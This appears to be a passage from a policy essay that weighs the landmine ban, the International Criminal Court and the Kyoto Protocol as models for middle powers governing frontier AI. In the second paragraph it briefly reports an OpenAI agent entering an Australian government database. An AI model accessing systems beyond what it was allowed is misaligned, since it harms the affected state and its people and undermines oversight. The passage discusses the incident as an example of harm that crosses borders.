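Supporters of middle-power leadership often prefer the mine ban as a precedent, because Canada moved quickly and bypassed the countries blocking progress. The comparison with AI fails mainly on military value. Most armies could replace anti-personnel mines with other weapons, yet five European states withdrew from the ban when they felt threatened. Advanced AI may be much harder for an army to give up. Campaigners for the ban could also use photographs of injured children to win public support, while the worst harm from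 AI has not happened yet.

The International Criminal Court is the closest analogy for harm that crosses borders. When an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government database, the harm occurred in Australia, much as a foreign soldier can commit a crime on a member state's territory. A group of states could claim authority over such incidents without claiming to govern all American AI. But a court acts after the harm, which is too late for a catastrophe. States may, however, have more leverage over AI companies than the court has over Putin, who can stay in Russia, because a company with offices and customers in Europe has assets that European courts can reach.

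The Kyoto Protocol resembles frontier AI more closely than the four main cases do, because the largest emitters had no binding limits. Its members could not stop emissions from rising elsewhere. But Germany's subsidies for solar power created demand that helped Chinese manufacturers make panels much more cheaply, and countries that had accepted no targets then bought them. Middle powers could similarly pay for safety methods that also make AI more reliable. American and Chinese developers might adopt those methods to improve their products, whether or not their governments joined an agency.
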